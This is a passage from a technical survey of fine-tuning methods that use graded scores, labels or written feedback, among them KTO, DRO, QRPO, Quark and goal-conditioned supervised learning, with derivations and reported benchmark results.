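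The proof for ML-RDPO also assumes that rating errors follow a normal distribution and that ratings and comparisons are independent once the two responses are fixed. Building the pairs from the scores breaks the second assumption, because the scores then determine the winner and the comparison adds no new evidence. In that case, it would make sense to choose a small $V$ so that the squared term dominates the loss.

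#### Tests with good and bad ratings

Viano and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and used a Claude model to judge their answers against GPT-4's on two chat benchmarks. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six pairings of model and benchmark, and came second or third in the others. ML-RDPO had the highest in two, and RPO, another method that uses both ratings and comparisons, had the highest in one. Methods that used only comparisons or only ratings did worse.

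Some of RDPO's lead over DPO could come from a weaker penalty for leaving the reference model. If the ratings match the hidden reward, RDPO with $\beta$ and $\beta_1$ both at 0.1 has the same optimal model as DPO with $\beta = 0.05$, but Viano and colleagues kept DPO's $\beta$ at 0.1.

To test noisy ratings, the two scores were swapped in 10% and then 30% of the pairs. With $\beta_1 = 1/40$, RDPO's results fell quickly as more pairs were swapped, but with $\beta_1 = 1/10$ they hardly changed. Adding random noise to the ratings led to a similar conclusion. ML-RDPO still did better than DPO when only half the pairs had ratings. A developer who doubts the scores should therefore start with a modest offset, and can check that choice by comparing a few values of $\beta_1$ on held-out prompts.

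### KTO and binary labels

All of these losses need two answers to each prompt. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), introduced in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), needs only one answer and a label marking it as good or bad. It is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

With $\rho$ again standing for the change in a response's log-probability from the reference model, the loss for one response is

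$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(\rho - z_0))] & \text{if it is good,}\\ \lambda_U\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - \rho))] & \text{if it is bad.}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the current model from the reference model, and it takes the place of the second answer in DPO. Since sampling new responses is slow, Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate $z_0$ by matching each prompt in a batch with another prompt's response, averaging the changes in log-probability, and replacing a negative average with zero. If training makes a certain kind of text more likely whatever the prompt, $z_0$ rises too and the loss on good responses doesn't improve.

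In the previous section's worked pair, the better answer's log-probability rose by 2 and the worse one's fell by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 0.5$ and both weights at 1, their KTO losses are 0.463 and 0.413, down from 0.5 each. In the version with displacement, where the changes are −2 and −7, the losses are 0.562 and 0.321. The fall in the better answer's log-probability now raises that answer's own loss, but the total losses for the two versions, 0.876 and 0.883, are still nearly equal.

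KTO also treats difficult examples differently from DPO. DPO makes its strongest updates on pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. KTO's updates are strongest when $\rho$ equals $z_0$ and weaken as $\rho$ moves away in either direction, so a good response that has become very unlikely under the model has little effect on training. This protects against wrong labels, but it can also reduce learning from correct examples that are difficult. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to work better on clean, consistent preferences and KTO on noisy ones.

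#### What the labels leave out

KTO can train on all ten responses in the invented log, including those to C, E, F and G. With a cutoff of 0.80, four are good and six are bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ is between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad responses. If $\lambda_U = 1$, $\lambda_D$ should therefore be between 1.5 and 2.25. For tasks such as preventing toxicity, where avoiding bad outputs matters more, they suggest a ratio below 1 may work better.

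A's 0.90 response now counts as good, whereas DPO would make it less likely. But the labels again omit all differences between responses on the same side of the cutoff. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving more weight to responses with extreme scores, and leave losses built directly on scores to future work.

#### Results against DPO

KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though Ethayarajh and colleagues made its labels by splitting up preference pairs. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 40.0% with DPO and 53.5% with KTO. KTO still reached 50.0% with only one response per prompt, which halved the data. On tests of general knowledge and coding, the methods scored within a point of each other. KTO's results depend heavily on its settings. Halving $\lambda_D$ from 1 to 0.5 lowered accuracy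 on a set of hard reasoning problems from 52.6% to 30.5%.

KTO also did better than DPO trained on the full data when 90% of the good responses were removed from one of KTO's training datasets and $\lambda_D$ was raised to compensate. This makes KTO useful for logs in which complaints far outnumber praise. Its large gain in mathematics may not carry over to other tasks, since DPO and KTO were almost level in the review-writing comparison by Jin and colleagues.

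Unit tests provide binary labels for code with little effort, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO for this kind of data.

### Fitting absolute scores

A method could use a single response and keep its full score if it knew how much more likely a response with that score should become. The DPO derivation contains the answer. For the best model,

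$$\beta\rho = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x),$$

so the target for each response is its reward minus a baseline for the prompt. If B's two answers were the only possible ones, each with a reference probability of 50%, the baseline at $\beta = 0.1$ would be 0.782. The targets for $\rho$ would be +0.68 for the answer that scored 0.85 and −3.82 for the one that scored 0.40. Together they give the 98.9% and 1.1% from the previous section.

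The difficulty is again computing $Z(x)$. Estimating it by sampling from the reference model works poorly because rare responses with very high rewards dominate the sum. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that if rewards followed a standard normal distribution, a reasonable estimate at $\beta = 0.1$ would take about $10^{40}$ samples. With only one response, the baseline doesn't cancel as it does in DPO. One of the next two methods therefore learns the baseline, and the other replaces the reward with one whose baseline has a simple formula.

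#### Direct reward optimisation

Direct reward optimisation (DRO), from Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, trains a second network, $V(x)$, to predict the baseline. Both networks minimise the same squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\rho\big)^2.$$

Training makes a response more likely if it scores above the prompt's baseline and less likely if it scores below, in proportion to the difference. Adding 0.5 to both of A's scores would raise the best $V$ for A by 0.5 and leave the language model's targets unchanged.

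Richemond and colleagues prove that only the best model and the true baseline together minimise the loss, provided the data cover every response the reference model could write. Real logs cover far fewer responses. With one response per prompt, a value network could bring the loss to zero by memorising each prompt's score, leaving the language model unchanged. DRO therefore depends on the value network learning a baseline that carries over between similar prompts.

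Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, using UltraFeedback ratings. For KTO, they labelled a response good if its score was above the average in its batch. PaLM 2, a larger language model, judged the answers:

| Comparison | 770M model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| DRO against the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
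| DRO against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

KTO's result was the best of three penalty strengths, while DRO ran at its default in the main comparison, so DRO's lead doesn't seem to come from poor tuning of KTO. The lead is consistent with scores being more useful than labels derived from them, although the two losses also differ in other ways. It was smaller on the larger model, and the experiments didn't compare DRO with DPO. Some UltraFeedback prompts have several rated responses, which makes DRO's baseline easier to learn than it would be from a log with one response per prompt.

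Training a separate value network takes extra memory and compute. When Richemond and colleagues instead shared weights between the value network and the language model, in a shorter run, the win rate against the starting model fell from 76.6% to 55.5%.

#### Quantile reward policy optimisation

Matrenok and colleagues replace each score with its rank among the reference model's own answers. Their method is called quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO). The quantile reward $q$ is the share of reference answers to the same prompt that score no higher than the logged response. If there are no ties, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, and the sum has an exact formula, $Z = \beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$. The loss is

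$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{QRPO}} = \big(q - \beta\log Z - \beta\rho\big)^2.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the baseline is 0.770, so only responses above the 77th percentile should become more likely. A response that beats 95% of the reference model's answers should become about 6 times as likely, and a median response about a fifteenth as likely.

The ranks make hard and easy prompts comparable. The only response to prompt F scored 0.30, but if the model's other attempts at F are worse, that response has a high quantile and training reinforces it. The response to prompt A that scored 0.90 could have a low quantile if the model usually does better on A. The gap between two responses is now measured in rank instead of raw score, although Matrenok and colleagues show that developers can transform the quantiles to give the reward a different shape.

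QRPO requires the developer to generate and score several reference answers per prompt before training. With five answers, the quantile can take only six values, and Matrenok and colleagues found that generating more improved the results. Generating five answers for each of the 85,000 toxicity prompts in the study by Li, Dong and colleagues would produce 425,000 answers, as many as DPO's pairs needed. QRPO isn't practical for the recommendation task because only the customer can rate a new suggestion.

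Ties at the top of the scale also cause a problem. If 40% of the reference answers share the best score, they all have a quantile of 1, and the formula would make each 10 times as likely, bringing their total probability to 400%. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate version for scores with few possible values.

They tested QRPO on LeetCode programming problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using the share of tests passed as the score:

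| Training | Average tests passed |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.9% ± 0.5 |
| SFT on correct programs | 18.8% ± 1.1 |
| SimPO | 22.3% ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 26.1% ± 1.8 |
| DPO | 30.2% ± 1.4 |
| QRPO | 32.7% ± 1.0 |

REBEL trains on pairs and fits the margin between the two responses to the difference in their scores. It scored below DPO, so including the score difference in the loss doesn't guarantee an improvement over DPO. QRPO beat DPO by 2.5 points, more than the spread of either result.

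Matrenok and colleagues trained each method in more than 200 settings, a much more thorough search than in most such comparisons, and QRPO had the best reward-model scores and AlpacaEval results in chat. In their experiments, DPO and SimPO strongly favoured long answers, while QRPO and REBEL did so less. Since REBEL also uses pairs, the bias probably comes from reducing scores to a winner and a loser rather than from using pairs.

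### What each method needs and keeps

This table compares the methods by the data they need and the information from the scores that reaches the loss:

| Method | Data needed per prompt | Order | Size of gap | Absolute level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered SFT | One scored response | Only across the cutoff | No | Above or below the cutoff |
| Plain DPO | Two responses, one marked as better | Yes | No | No |
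| Offset DPO and RDPO | Two responses and their score gap | Yes | Yes | No |
| ML-RDPO | Two responses, with a score gap for some pairs | Yes | Where recorded | No |
| KTO | One response labelled good or bad | Only across the cutoff | No | Above or below the cutoff |
| DRO | One scored response, preferably more | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the value network absorbs it |
| QRPO | One scored response and several scored reference answers | Yes | As a difference in rank | Only relative to the reference model |

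Li and colleagues compared their goal-conditioned models with KTO and weighted SFT, but not with offset DPO, RDPO, ML-RDPO, DRO or QRPO, so their results can't show whether goal labels make better use of the scores than those five losses do.

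## Training on every response with a label for its quality

Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) uses the ordinary SFT loss but adds each response's score to the model's input as a label. The training data can therefore include poor responses, even when they are the only answers to a prompt, as with prompts F and G in the invented log. After training, the developer adds the best label to every new prompt.

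### Interval goals

An interval goal is a label for the range that a response's score falls in. Li and colleagues sort all logged responses by score, divide them into $K$ bins with equal numbers of responses, and add one new token to the model's vocabulary for each bin. If $g_i$ is the label of response $y_i$, each token probability in the SFT loss becomes $\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i, g_i, y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1})$.

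With five bins of two, the invented log looks like this:

| Label | Responses | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A (0.95), A (0.90) | 0.925 |
| 4 | B (0.85), C (0.80) | 0.825 |
| 3 | D (0.70), D (0.65) | 0.675 |
| 2 | E (0.60), B (0.40) | 0.50 |
| 1 | F (0.30), G (0.20) | 0.25 |

The labels distinguish a response scoring 0.80 from one scoring 0.20, which the top-three cutoff did not, but they don't distinguish between responses in the same bin. Each bin holds the same number of responses rather than covering an equal range of scores, so 0.60 and 0.40 share a label even though 0.65 and 0.60 have different ones.

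Suppose the developer asks for a label-5 answer to B. The training log contains B with labels 4 and 2, and label 5 only with A, so the model has to learn what label 5 means in general and apply that to B. Filtered SFT with a top-20% cutoff would keep exactly the two label-5 responses, so any advantage over that filter has to come from the other eight.

B is the only prompt in the log that appears with two different labels. For every other prompt, the model could learn to reproduce the logged answers from the prompt alone and ignore the label. Li and colleagues' toxicity data has only one response per prompt, so this is true of every prompt in it. The model can then learn what the labels mean only by comparing answers to different prompts, and a low label may partly reflect a difficult prompt rather than a poor answer.

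Exact scores hold more information than score bands, but they worked badly as labels. When Li and colleagues fed the exact score to the model through an extra layer, the Beyond Score for code fell from 0.650 to 0.485. Writing the score into the prompt as a number with two decimals gave 0.506, compared with 0.662 for score bands written in words. They attribute this to having too few examples of each goal. Dividing the 20,000 programs into five bins puts about 4,000 in each, while a hundred two-decimal scores would average 200 programs each.

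Interval goals don't reliably beat filtered SFT. On Qwen3-4B they raised the Beyond Score from 0.563 to 0.650, while the share of programs passing their tests barely changed. On Llama-3.1-8B the score was slightly lower than with SFT, at 0.501 against 0.515. Li and colleagues blame the model's tendency to imitate the average of the top bin, and propose labels that give only a minimum score.

### Relabelling in reinforcement learning

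The idea came from training agents to act in games and robotics. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) traces it to Upside-Down RL, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2019, and to a similar method, Reward Conditioned Policies. Upside-Down RL takes the desired reward as an input and predicts the action, whereas many reinforcement-learning methods predict how much reward an action will bring. Both Upside-Down RL and Reward Conditioned Policies were designed for online training.

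Related work used places instead of rewards as goals. If a robot arm is meant to reach the left side of a table but ends up on the right, the failed attempt still demonstrates how to reach the right. Hindsight experience replay therefore relabels each recorded attempt as though its final state had been the goal. Ghosh and colleagues trained on relabelled attempts with supervised learning alone and called the method goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL). They also proved guarantees for it, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that these don't carry over to rewards. GCSL for language models similarly treats the score a response received as its goal, so G's only answer, though a failed attempt at a good response, is a correct example of a response that scores 0.20.

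The Decision Transformer (2021) brought reward conditioning to offline data. It uses a transformer to predict each action from the full history and the reward still to be earned. If the target is 10 and the agent has earned 3, the model predicts the next action given a remaining reward of 7. *RvS* (2021) treats target rewards and target locations as goals within one framework, in which the model predicts an action from the current state and any description of the outcome.

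### Quark, SteerLM and conditional training

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, combined reward conditioning with two ideas from language modelling, control codes (tokens that set a text's style) and a KL penalty. Their method alternates between three steps. The current model writes responses to the training prompts, and a scoring program rates them. The researchers add these to a growing pool of data, sort the pool by score and divide it into equal bins, each with its own token. They then train the model on examples from every bin by maximising

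$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_k}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,g_k) - \beta\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,g_k,y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $D_k$ holds the examples in bin $k$, $g_k$ is that bin's token, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The reference model sees no label, so the penalty keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to the original ones whatever label it gets. In the next round the model writes new responses with the top bin's token in the prompt.

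This loop makes Quark an online method, whereas Li and colleagues' interval-goal version sorts a fixed log once and trains on it. They took the number of bins and the KL penalty for toxicity from Quark.

Lu and colleagues tested Quark on toxicity, sentiment and repetition. On toxicity, it did better than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard online reinforcement-learning method. In the sentiment test, GPT-2 Large had to write positive continuations of prompts that it had always continued negatively. It did so 46.6% of the time after training with Quark and 43.1% after training with PPO. In the repetition test, which used a smaller GPT-2, Quark cut the share of repeated word pairs from 69.2% to 39.9%. A loss aimed directly at repetition cut it to 24.1%, and combining that loss with Quark cut it to 18.8%.

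SteerLM (2023) uses several labels per response instead of a single score. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as SFT conditioned on annotated attributes such as humour and toxicity, which lets users adjust each one separately. Li and colleagues group it with Quark because both rely on a reward model for online updates.

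The best independent comparison of labelling with filtering comes from pretraining. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. In their "conditional training", a program scores each sentence or line of code and puts a "good" or "bad" token in front of it, depending on whether the score reaches a cutoff. When the trained model is used, its prompt starts with the "good" token. Labelling individual sentences worked substantially better than labelling whole documents.

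"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compared conditional training, in which the model trains on all the text with labels for its quality, with filtering out bad documents, two ways of weighting text by its score, and a loss that makes bad text less likely. The tasks were avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information and following a style guide for Python code. Conditional training was the only method to reach the best available trade-off between good scores and general ability on all three, although filtering gave better scores for code style. Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

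This supports keeping bad text with a label instead of deleting it. However, the labels were binary, and the gains were largest when training included them from the start. Fine-tuning an ordinary model with the same labels, on 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens, reduced toxicity much less. A developer with a log of responses is also limited to fine-tuning an existing model.

### Written criticism as the label

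Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, use written feedback instead of a score. They argue that a reviewer might give 0.8 to both a correct but wordy answer and a concise one full of typos, even though the two have different faults. To train their feedback-conditional policy (FCP), they put the feedback before the prompt and train on the response with the ordinary loss. When using the trained model, the developer writes the feedback that the answer should deserve, such as "correct and clear".

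Qwen2.5-7B, a model that had not been trained to follow instructions, wrote eight answers to each question. The researchers dropped questions where all eight were right or all were wrong, and picked one right and one wrong answer to each of the rest. GPT-5-nano, a small model from OpenAI, wrote the feedback. As a baseline, they ran filtered SFT on correct answers only. These are average accuracies:

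| Offline training | Five maths benchmarks | Three general reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Feedback-conditional | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| SFT on correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |

Filtering scored slightly higher on both. Luo and colleagues attribute this to noise, since their method learns from every response and its feedback, while the filter keeps only answers known to be correct. They also used correctness to select their own data, so the experiment doesn't show that criticism can replace an answer key. Maths may be a poor test of written feedback, because what matters there is mostly whether the answer is right. An additional online stage raised the feedback-conditional model to 38.7% on maths, about the same as a standard reinforcement-learning method at 38.4%.

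The order of the answer and the criticism in training matters. Critique fine-tuning, which trains a model to write the criticism after seeing the answer, reached only 9.1% on maths with the same coarse feedback, far below the model's score before fine-tuning.

### Preference pairs with goals

Zhang and colleagues add goals to DPO by including a target score $g$ in the prompt. They define the reward of a response as $-(g - r)^2$, where $r$ is its actual score. The best response is then the one whose score is closest to $g$, so each ordinary pair yields two new pairs, one for each response's score. For B, the 0.85 answer is preferred when the prompt includes "score 0.85", and the 0.40 answer is preferred when it includes "score 0.40". DPO trains the model on both pairs. When the model is in use, the developer asks for the highest possible score, even if no logged response reached it.

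For A, the answer scored 0.90 is rejected under one goal and preferred under the other, so training no longer always lowers its probability. On held-out UltraFeedback data, ordinary DPO substantially lowered the probability of rejected answers that had scored above 5 out of 10, while the goal-conditioned version lowered it only slightly.

The researchers then measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark where a language model judges the answers, with a correction for length:

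| Training on UltraFeedback | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-It |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 49.2% |
| DPO | 21.5% | 50.7% |
| DPO with goals | 31.2% | 59.3% |
| DPO with goals, half the prompts | 29.6% | 53.1% |

The last row uses as many pairs as ordinary DPO, so the gain doesn't come only from doubling the dataset. Improvements on academic benchmarks were much smaller. Qwen's average rose from 53.7% with DPO to 54.5% with goals, and a Mistral model's average fell slightly. In another chat comparison, DPO with goals had a higher win rate than SteerLM.

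Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen with ordinary DPO, used that model's implicit rewards as the scores, and then repeated the training with goals. The win rate was 32.6%, slightly higher than with GPT-4's scores. The implicit rewards came from the preference pairs alone, so much of the benefit seems to come from training with goals rather than from the extra information in graded scores.

### When conditioning on a good outcome works

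With unlimited data, Bayes' rule determines what a model does when the developer asks for label $g$:

$$\pi(y\mid x,g) = \pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{p(g\mid x,y)}{p(g\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution that generated the logged responses, and $p(g\mid x,y)$ is the probability that response $y$ to prompt $x$ gets label $g$. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive this rule for agents, and *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the version for continuous rewards. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), treats alignment in general this way, with the pretrained model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence.

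If the scorer always gives the same response the same score, $p(g\mid x,y)$ is either 0 or 1. Conditioning on the top label then samples from the top-bin answers to that prompt in their original proportions, as a model perfectly trained on those answers alone would. Luo and colleagues also show that the Bayes formula solves the RLHF objective with $\beta = 1$ if the reward is the logarithm of the probability of getting the requested feedback. Conditioning therefore has a similar objective to DPO, but its basic form has no setting for how far to move from the original model.

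#### Coverage

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove how far the result can fall short of the request. If we treat a whole response as one action and scores run from 0 to 1, their bound becomes

$$f - J \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right),$$

where $f$ is the requested score and $J$ the average score obtained. The coverage $\alpha$ is the smallest chance, on any prompt, that the source of the log reaches the requested score. The noise $\epsilon$ is the largest chance that a response receives something other than its usual score. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the shortfall is at most 0.07. If only one response in a hundred reaches the requested score, the bound is 1.02, which guarantees nothing.

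Without noise, the shortfall is zero, but only if good answers are possible for every prompt. In the invented log, only A has any answers in the top bin. If the source could never write a top-bin answer to G, the theorem doesn't apply when someone requests one.

Rare top scores cause a second difficulty when the log is finite. Training minimises the average loss across all the labels, so that loss can be low even when the model fits poorly on the one label that the developer will use. Brandfonbrener and colleagues find that the guarantee improves with more data at a similar rate to the guarantee for imitating only the best attempts. The theory therefore gives no general reason to prefer labels to filtering, although labels could still do better if the model can learn something from low-scoring responses that also helps with high-scoring ones.

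Coverage is a more serious problem for agents that take many steps. A high total reward may require a long run of good steps within one attempt, and the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Conditioning also can't, in general, combine the good first half of one attempt with the good second half of another.

#### Lucky scores

Noise in the scores matters because asking the model for a high score also selects for answers that were lucky. Suppose that half the logged answers to a prompt are careful and always score 0.9, while the other half are gambles that score 1.0 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise. Every answer that scored 1.0 was a gamble, so a model asked for 1.0 will always gamble and will score 0.05 on average. Reward-weighted SFT on the same data would give the careful answer about 95% of the time, because it in effect weights each kind of answer by its average score.

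The developer could fix this case by asking for 0.9 instead. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give another in which no request works. In terms of thumbs-up ratings, suppose that 10% of logged answers are good and get a thumbs-up 90% of the time, while the rest are poor and get one 10% of the time. The share of good answers among those with a thumbs-up is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5.$$

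A model asked for a thumbs-up would give poor answers half the time and earn a thumbs-up on 50% of its answers. That is better than the 18% in the log but far below the 90% it could get by always giving good answers. Filtered SFT on the answers with a thumbs-up would have the same problem.

Repeated ratings make the labels more reliable. If three people rate each answer independently and the label follows the majority, 79% of the answers labelled good really are good. A developer who can't afford this for the whole log could have only the top bin rated again. If the bin's average score drops sharply the second time, many of its responses were there because their first ratings were too high by chance.

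How much luck affects a label depends on the scorer. Luck plays no part in a fixed toxicity classifier's scores, although the model will learn the classifier's consistent mistakes. Customer ratings vary with the customer and their mood, and a program's running time varies between runs. Grouping scores into bins removes small variations, except when a score is near the edge of a bin.

In goal-labelled DPO, the quality of the reward model affected which labels were useful. Zhang and colleagues built preference pairs with a weak reward model and a strong one, and tried a variant that used only the preferred answer's score as a goal. With the weak reward model, this variant had a win rate of 44.7%, against 48.2% when both answers' scores were used. With the strong one, it reached 48.7%. They suggest that a weak reward model often rejects the better answer by mistake, and that using the rejected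 answer's score as well keeps training from suppressing that answer.

### Keeping poor responses in the data

Quark provides some evidence that poor responses are useful. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the top bin, toxicity fell further, but the diversity of word pairs dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, rose from 12.7 to 21.9. They suspect that the model overfitted the small set of best responses. Li and colleagues' results are partial evidence against using poor responses, since their threshold labels worked better without the goals below the median.

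The disadvantage is that a model that can tell good responses from bad ones can also produce bad ones on request. Luo and colleagues measured this by giving their model different kinds of feedback before the questions in MATH500, a set of maths problems:

| Requested feedback | Correct answers | Answers containing code |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% |
| Correct but wordy | 61.1% | 46.3% |
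| Correct, with unnecessary code | 53.9% | 74.3% |
| Incoherent and incomplete | 17.1% | 55.6% |

Before this training, the model got 63.8% right. A request for incoherent work therefore lowered accuracy far more than a request for good work raised it, and the model trained with feedback labels seems to have learnt to do poor work when asked for it. The standard instruction-tuned version of the same model scored between 76% and 78% with all four requests. Luo and colleagues attribute this to training only on verified good answers.

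With Quark's tokens, too, text became steadily more toxic from the best label to the worst. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the tokens for the worst bins before releasing a model, which is possible because each token has its own entry in the model's parameters. They expect this to make undesirable output less common but not to prevent it. Deleting the labels isn't possible when they are ordinary words, because the model needs those words in other text. The developer of a hosted product can choose the label, but a user might still type a request for a low score into the prompt.

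Korbak and colleagues searched automatically for hostile prompts that would provoke undesirable text from a model given the "good" label. It still produced much less of this text than a model with ordinary pretraining, so labelled bad examples don't necessarily make a model easier to provoke while the good label is in place. But if the worst responses in a log would be dangerous on request, it is probably safer to remove them before training. Another option, for goal-labelled DPO with a reliable judge, is the variant that uses only the better answer's goal, because it never trains the model to prefer the worse answer.

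## Goals stated as thresholds in plain language

With interval goals, a model trained on the best label still learns to imitate the responses in the top bin. Li and colleagues instead propose a threshold goal, which sets only a minimum score for a response. They call the method GCSL-bey (for "beyond threshold") when the label is a special token, and GCSL-bey-NL when it is a natural-language instruction.

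### Building the training rows

The procedure starts from the same five equal bins as interval goals, and the lowest score in each bin becomes a threshold. A response is an example for its own bin's threshold and for every lower one, since a response that scored 0.85 has also scored at least 0.40. If the thresholds are $\tau_1 < \dots < \tau_K$ and response $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$ falls in bin $q_i$, its training rows are

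$$\{(x_i,\; \text{score} \ge \tau_k,\; y_i) : k \le q_i,\; k \in \mathcal{H}\},$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of thresholds that the developer keeps. The loss is the ordinary SFT loss with the goal added to the input. Without any filter, the invented log gives 30 rows:

| Threshold | Responses that meet it | Rows | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | All ten | 10 | 0.635 |
| 0.40 | All except F and G | 8 | 0.731 |
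| 0.65 | Both for A, the better one for B, C, both for D | 6 | 0.808 |
| 0.80 | Both for A, the better one for B, C | 4 | 0.875 |
| 0.90 | Both for A | 2 | 0.925 |

Eighty percent of these rows have goals of 0.65 or less, which nobody will request from the finished model. Li and colleagues therefore keep only thresholds above the log's median score. The median here is 0.675, so only the thresholds 0.80 and 0.90 remain. That leaves six rows from four responses. Each of A's answers appears twice, and the answers scoring 0.85 and 0.80 appear once each.

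The other six responses meet neither threshold, so training never uses them. This goal filter discards 60% of any log that divides into five equal bins. In the code experiment, it would reduce 20,000 programs to the best 8,000, which would produce 12,000 training rows. The previous section's main argument for labels was that they let a developer keep poor responses in the data, and filtered threshold training gives up most of that benefit. Its advantage is that the model never practises writing poor answers on request.

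The filter also needs scores that are reasonably spread out. If more than half of a shop's customers give five stars, the median is five stars and no threshold can be set above it.

In the plain-language version, the toxicity instruction is "Generate a response with a non-toxicity score greater than 0.80", followed by an explanation that scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the least toxic. The code instruction is for "a correct Python solution with an Efficiency Score greater than 0.82", followed by a similar explanation of the scale. After training, the developer puts the instruction with the highest threshold into every prompt.

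### Relational commands in Upside-Down RL

Li and colleagues acknowledge that requests for more than a given reward go back to Upside-Down RL. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed an extra input that changes a command from "obtain this much reward" to "obtain more than this reward". The training examples are past episodes relabelled with half the reward they earned, three quarters, seven eighths and so on. An episode that earned 8 would serve as an example for "more than 4", "more than 6" and "more than 7".

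Schmidhuber also described something close to the goal filter. An agent that only has to learn one rewarding behaviour could ignore most of its less rewarding trials. It might then forget how to obey commands to achieve low rewards, but that hardly matters to a developer who only wants good answers.

In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues tested commands to get less than, exactly or more than a given reward. In their first experiment, the agent chose among six options with rewards from 1 to 6. When told to get more than a given amount, the trained agent mostly chose the option with a reward of 6. The second experiment used CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and the same kind of command consistently produced only slightly more reward than the stated amount.

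Ashley and colleagues suspect that the mix of training examples explains the difference. In the first experiment, the agent learned from its latest 100 episodes, which increasingly had high rewards, while in CartPole it learned from its whole history. A model asked for "more than 0.80" will therefore tend to give whatever kind of qualifying answer was common in training, not necessarily the best possible one.

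*Spinning Straw into Gold* applies similar relabelling to language-model agents. A second language model reads each completed attempt and describes all the goals the agent actually achieved, and these descriptions become the labels for further fine-tuning. This improved both SFT and DPO. The goals in that work are different things to accomplish rather than levels of quality, so it is stronger evidence for relabelling with written goals than for using thresholds.

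### Can the model exceed the average of its examples?

According to Li and colleagues, imitation in SFT brings a model towards the average quality of its training subset. They present threshold goals as a way past this limit, but accept that their bound from the SFT section applies at any fixed threshold. The examples for the highest threshold are exactly the top fifth of the log, the same ones that the top interval label or filtered SFT with a 20% cutoff would use. A model that fitted the 0.90 rows perfectly would average 0.925 on prompt A, regardless of what it had learned from the other rows.

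Any gain over filtering must therefore come from outside those rows. One possible source is the weights that all the goals share, since training on "at least 0.80" also changes how the model responds to "at least 0.90". The other is what the model learned in pretraining, which a written goal may help it apply. Li and colleagues argue that training across thresholds teaches a general pattern of improvement, which the model can continue on new prompts. They compare this to few-shot prompting, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its context. That comparison supports generalisation to new cases but doesn't show that a model will do better than its examples.

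Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that a conditioned model can learn from all $N$ attempts in a log because it shares weights across labels, while imitating the best 20% uses only $0.2N$. However, the conditioned model has to learn a different behaviour for each label, which may cancel some of the advantage.

After the goal filter, only the second-best fifth of the log can improve results for the highest goal in this way. The filter improved results in both tasks where Li and colleagues tested it, which suggests that the model learns little about good responses from the worst ones.

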